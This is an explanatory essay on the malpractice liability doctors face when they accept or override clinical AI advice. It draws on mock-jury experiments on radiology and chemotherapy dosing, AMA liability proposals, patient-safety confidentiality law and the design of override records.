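Whether doctors are right to fear overriding depends partly on how jurors react. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 about one who missed a cancer. Each read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the patient's family.

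| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors told that 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, support for the patient was 16.6 points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when no AI was used (P = .01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, support did not differ significantly from the version without AI. A radiologist therefore takes on considerable legal risk by rejecting an "abnormal" AI result and gains little legal protection by agreeing with a "normal" one.

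Legal risk could explain why Bernstein and colleagues found a significant effect of keeping the AI's result on record for false alarms but not for missed cancers. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm can defend that decision in court, but one who accepts a false "normal" has missed a cancer and has little protection. Still, the two effects in their experiment were about the same size, so there is little evidence for this explanation.

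Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist much more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. The large effect in the brain bleed case is a little strange, because if half of the AI's flags are correct, a flag means a 50% chance of a bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. The researchers suggest that the error rate helps the radiologist by reminding jurors that AI is imperfect. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein describes a common belief that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

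A hospital could therefore help its clinicians by storing local error rates for each version of the software with the log. But the study tested only one error rate for each type of result. If only 2% of a tool's flags were wrong, jurors who learned this might judge an override more harshly.

In every version of the experiments where the AI disagreed with the radiologist, the AI was right and the patient came to harm. Real lawsuits involve the same selection, because patients rarely sue over an override that spared them a needless operation. Jurors therefore see a harmful override without the doctor's earlier good ones. The experiments also leave out much of a trial, including competing expert witnesses.

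### The same treatment with different advice

The penalty for disagreeing with an AI seems smaller in treatment decisions, which leave more room for judgement than an error that is plain in hindsight, such as a missed bleed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor who consults an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

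Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with adults in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The table gives the average ratings. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

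| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of disagreeing with the AI. In both, the doctor gives the standard dose and the patient is harmed, so only the AI's advice differs. Disagreeing lowered the rating by 1.2 points among US adults in 2020, 0.4 among US adults in 2023, 0.3 among German adults and 0.2 among German physicians. The drop among German physicians could easily be due to chance.

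The general pattern held in the newer US sample, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the penalty was about a third of its earlier size. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from changes in recruitment and question wording. Even in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored above the middle of the scale.

Giving an unusual dose when the AI has recommended the standard one is riskier. German physicians rated that decision 0.7 points lower than accepting the standard dose. A doctor with a good reason to depart from standard care therefore has more to explain when the AI has recommended standard care. When the AI recommends something unusual, the newer study found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice.

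### The American Medical Association's proposals

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite proper use. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

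The AMA had set out a liability framework the month before. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who pays if someone sues.

An Alabama lawsuit shows why doctors worry about contracts. After a patient died, the family sued over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The public seems to assign blame similarly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

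Legal protection could reduce the pressure to accept doubtful advice, depending on its wording. A law that protects doctors who use a tool "as intended" might clearly cover someone who follows bad advice but leave it unclear whether it covers someone who rejects good advice. Accepting the tool's advice would then become even safer than overriding it. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to protect reasonable overrides on the same terms.

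### How a record can protect the clinician

The record can also help the doctor's defence. Dean Sittig, an informatics professor interviewed in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), says the notes should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. A decision that turns out to be wrong then looks like an error of judgement instead of carelessness. David Bates, a Harvard professor of medicine, advises doctors to write down why a recommendation doesn't suit the particular patient. For example, a woman who has had a hysterectomy doesn't need the pregnancy test that the software suggests.

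Bates goes further, saying that emergency doctors are generally in a better legal position with decision aids than without them. This is hard to reconcile with the mock-jury results, in which jurors were harsher on a radiologist when an AI had found the bleed. Bates and Sittig gave expert opinions in 2023, mostly about alerts that doctors have good reason to reject. The mock-jury experiments did not test whether a written reason helps. The opinions and the results could both be right if jurors forgive a doctor who explained her override and punish one who apparently ignored the AI. An experiment could test this by adding one sentence of explanation to the radiologist's report.

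A related experiment suggests that jurors care how the doctor reached her decision. The researchers gave 282 people the brain bleed case, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it before the AI gave its result and again afterwards. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study when no AI was involved.

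The experiment doesn't show whether jurors valued the second look or the independent first opinion. If they valued the first opinion, hospitals have an extra reason to record it, since researchers also need it to measure how often advice changes decisions. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and he leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal benefit.

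Recording a first opinion also creates a risk for the radiologist. Suppose she reports a bleed, then changes her mind after seeing a "normal" result from the AI. If the patient did have a bleed, the log contains proof that she had the right answer and gave it up. Some radiologists might respond by making their first opinion vague, and others by refusing to change it. Either response would make the record less useful for measuring the AI's influence.

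Being answerable for a decision may also make people more careful. A doctor who has to give a reason must at least think of one, and she may notice while writing it that it is poor. But Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in their experiment that each person's performance would be evaluated against the others', and wrong advice still often misled them. This is a small reason not to rely on accountability, though nobody can say whether the radiologists would have done worse without being told, because all of them were.

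### What the law keeps confidential

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 exempts from discovery analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports so that hospitals can learn from them. The act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, other original records, or information that exists separately from the hospital's safety reporting.

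A log of what the AI displayed and what the doctor clicked probably isn't protected, and sending a copy to a patient safety organisation wouldn't protect the original. Reviewers' opinions about whether the override was justified could stay confidential if the hospital produced them within its protected reporting system. State laws also protect some peer review, in which clinicians assess one another's work, but their scope varies.

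The comments that clinicians type into an alert window are often the most useful part of the log, but they could also appear in court. A doctor who types an angry complaint at the end of a bad shift probably isn't thinking about that. If hospitals remind staff of the possibility, they will get more careful comments but probably fewer honest ones.

### Reducing the pressure to accept

The remedy Bernstein and colleagues tested was deleting the AI's results, and its drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits. Deletion might prevent some unneeded scans, but investigators could no longer find out what the software had advised, and the hospital would lose the data it needs to detect faults. Hospitals and developers subject to logging laws may not be allowed to delete the results anyway.

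A hospital can instead keep two records. The legal record would hold what the software showed, what the clinician did and any reason that belongs in the patient's notes. A separate learning record would hold the reviewers' verdicts and clinicians' franker accounts of their decisions, including times they regretted accepting the AI's recommendation. A doctor might admit in the learning record that she ordered a biopsy only because she was afraid to contradict the AI, a reason an ordinary log would not capture.

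Under this arrangement, the override itself stays in the legal record, so a doctor who fears being sued still has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation. Confidentiality can also disadvantage patients, who may never learn that reviewers found a fault in the software that injured them. A hospital that uses confidential review should still use the ordinary record to tell the patient what happened.

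Many systems ask for a reason only when the clinician disagrees, so overriding requires writing a sentence while accepting takes one click. Asking for reasons on some acceptances too addresses this extra work. Suppose clinicians respond to 1,000 recommendations and override 100. A system that asks about every override collects 100 reasons. One that asks about a random tenth of all responses also collects about 100, roughly 90 for acceptances and 10 for overrides. The total work is the same, but a tired doctor can't avoid it by accepting the recommendation.

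The hospital would lose about 90 explanations of overrides, some of which might have exposed a faulty alert. It could keep an optional comment box on every alert and still require a note for the most dangerous overrides, as Bates recommends. The random questions would also give reviewers clinicians' own accounts of why they agreed, which reviewers rarely have.

None of these remedies should be hard to test. A hospital could randomly assign some departments to fill out a form only for overrides and others to fill one out for a random tenth of their responses to the AI, then give both groups cases with known answers that include some wrong advice. If the second group rejects more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, the overrides-only form was discouraging good overrides. If it rejects more of both, the hospital would have to compare the errors prevented with the errors added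 before changing the form everywhere.
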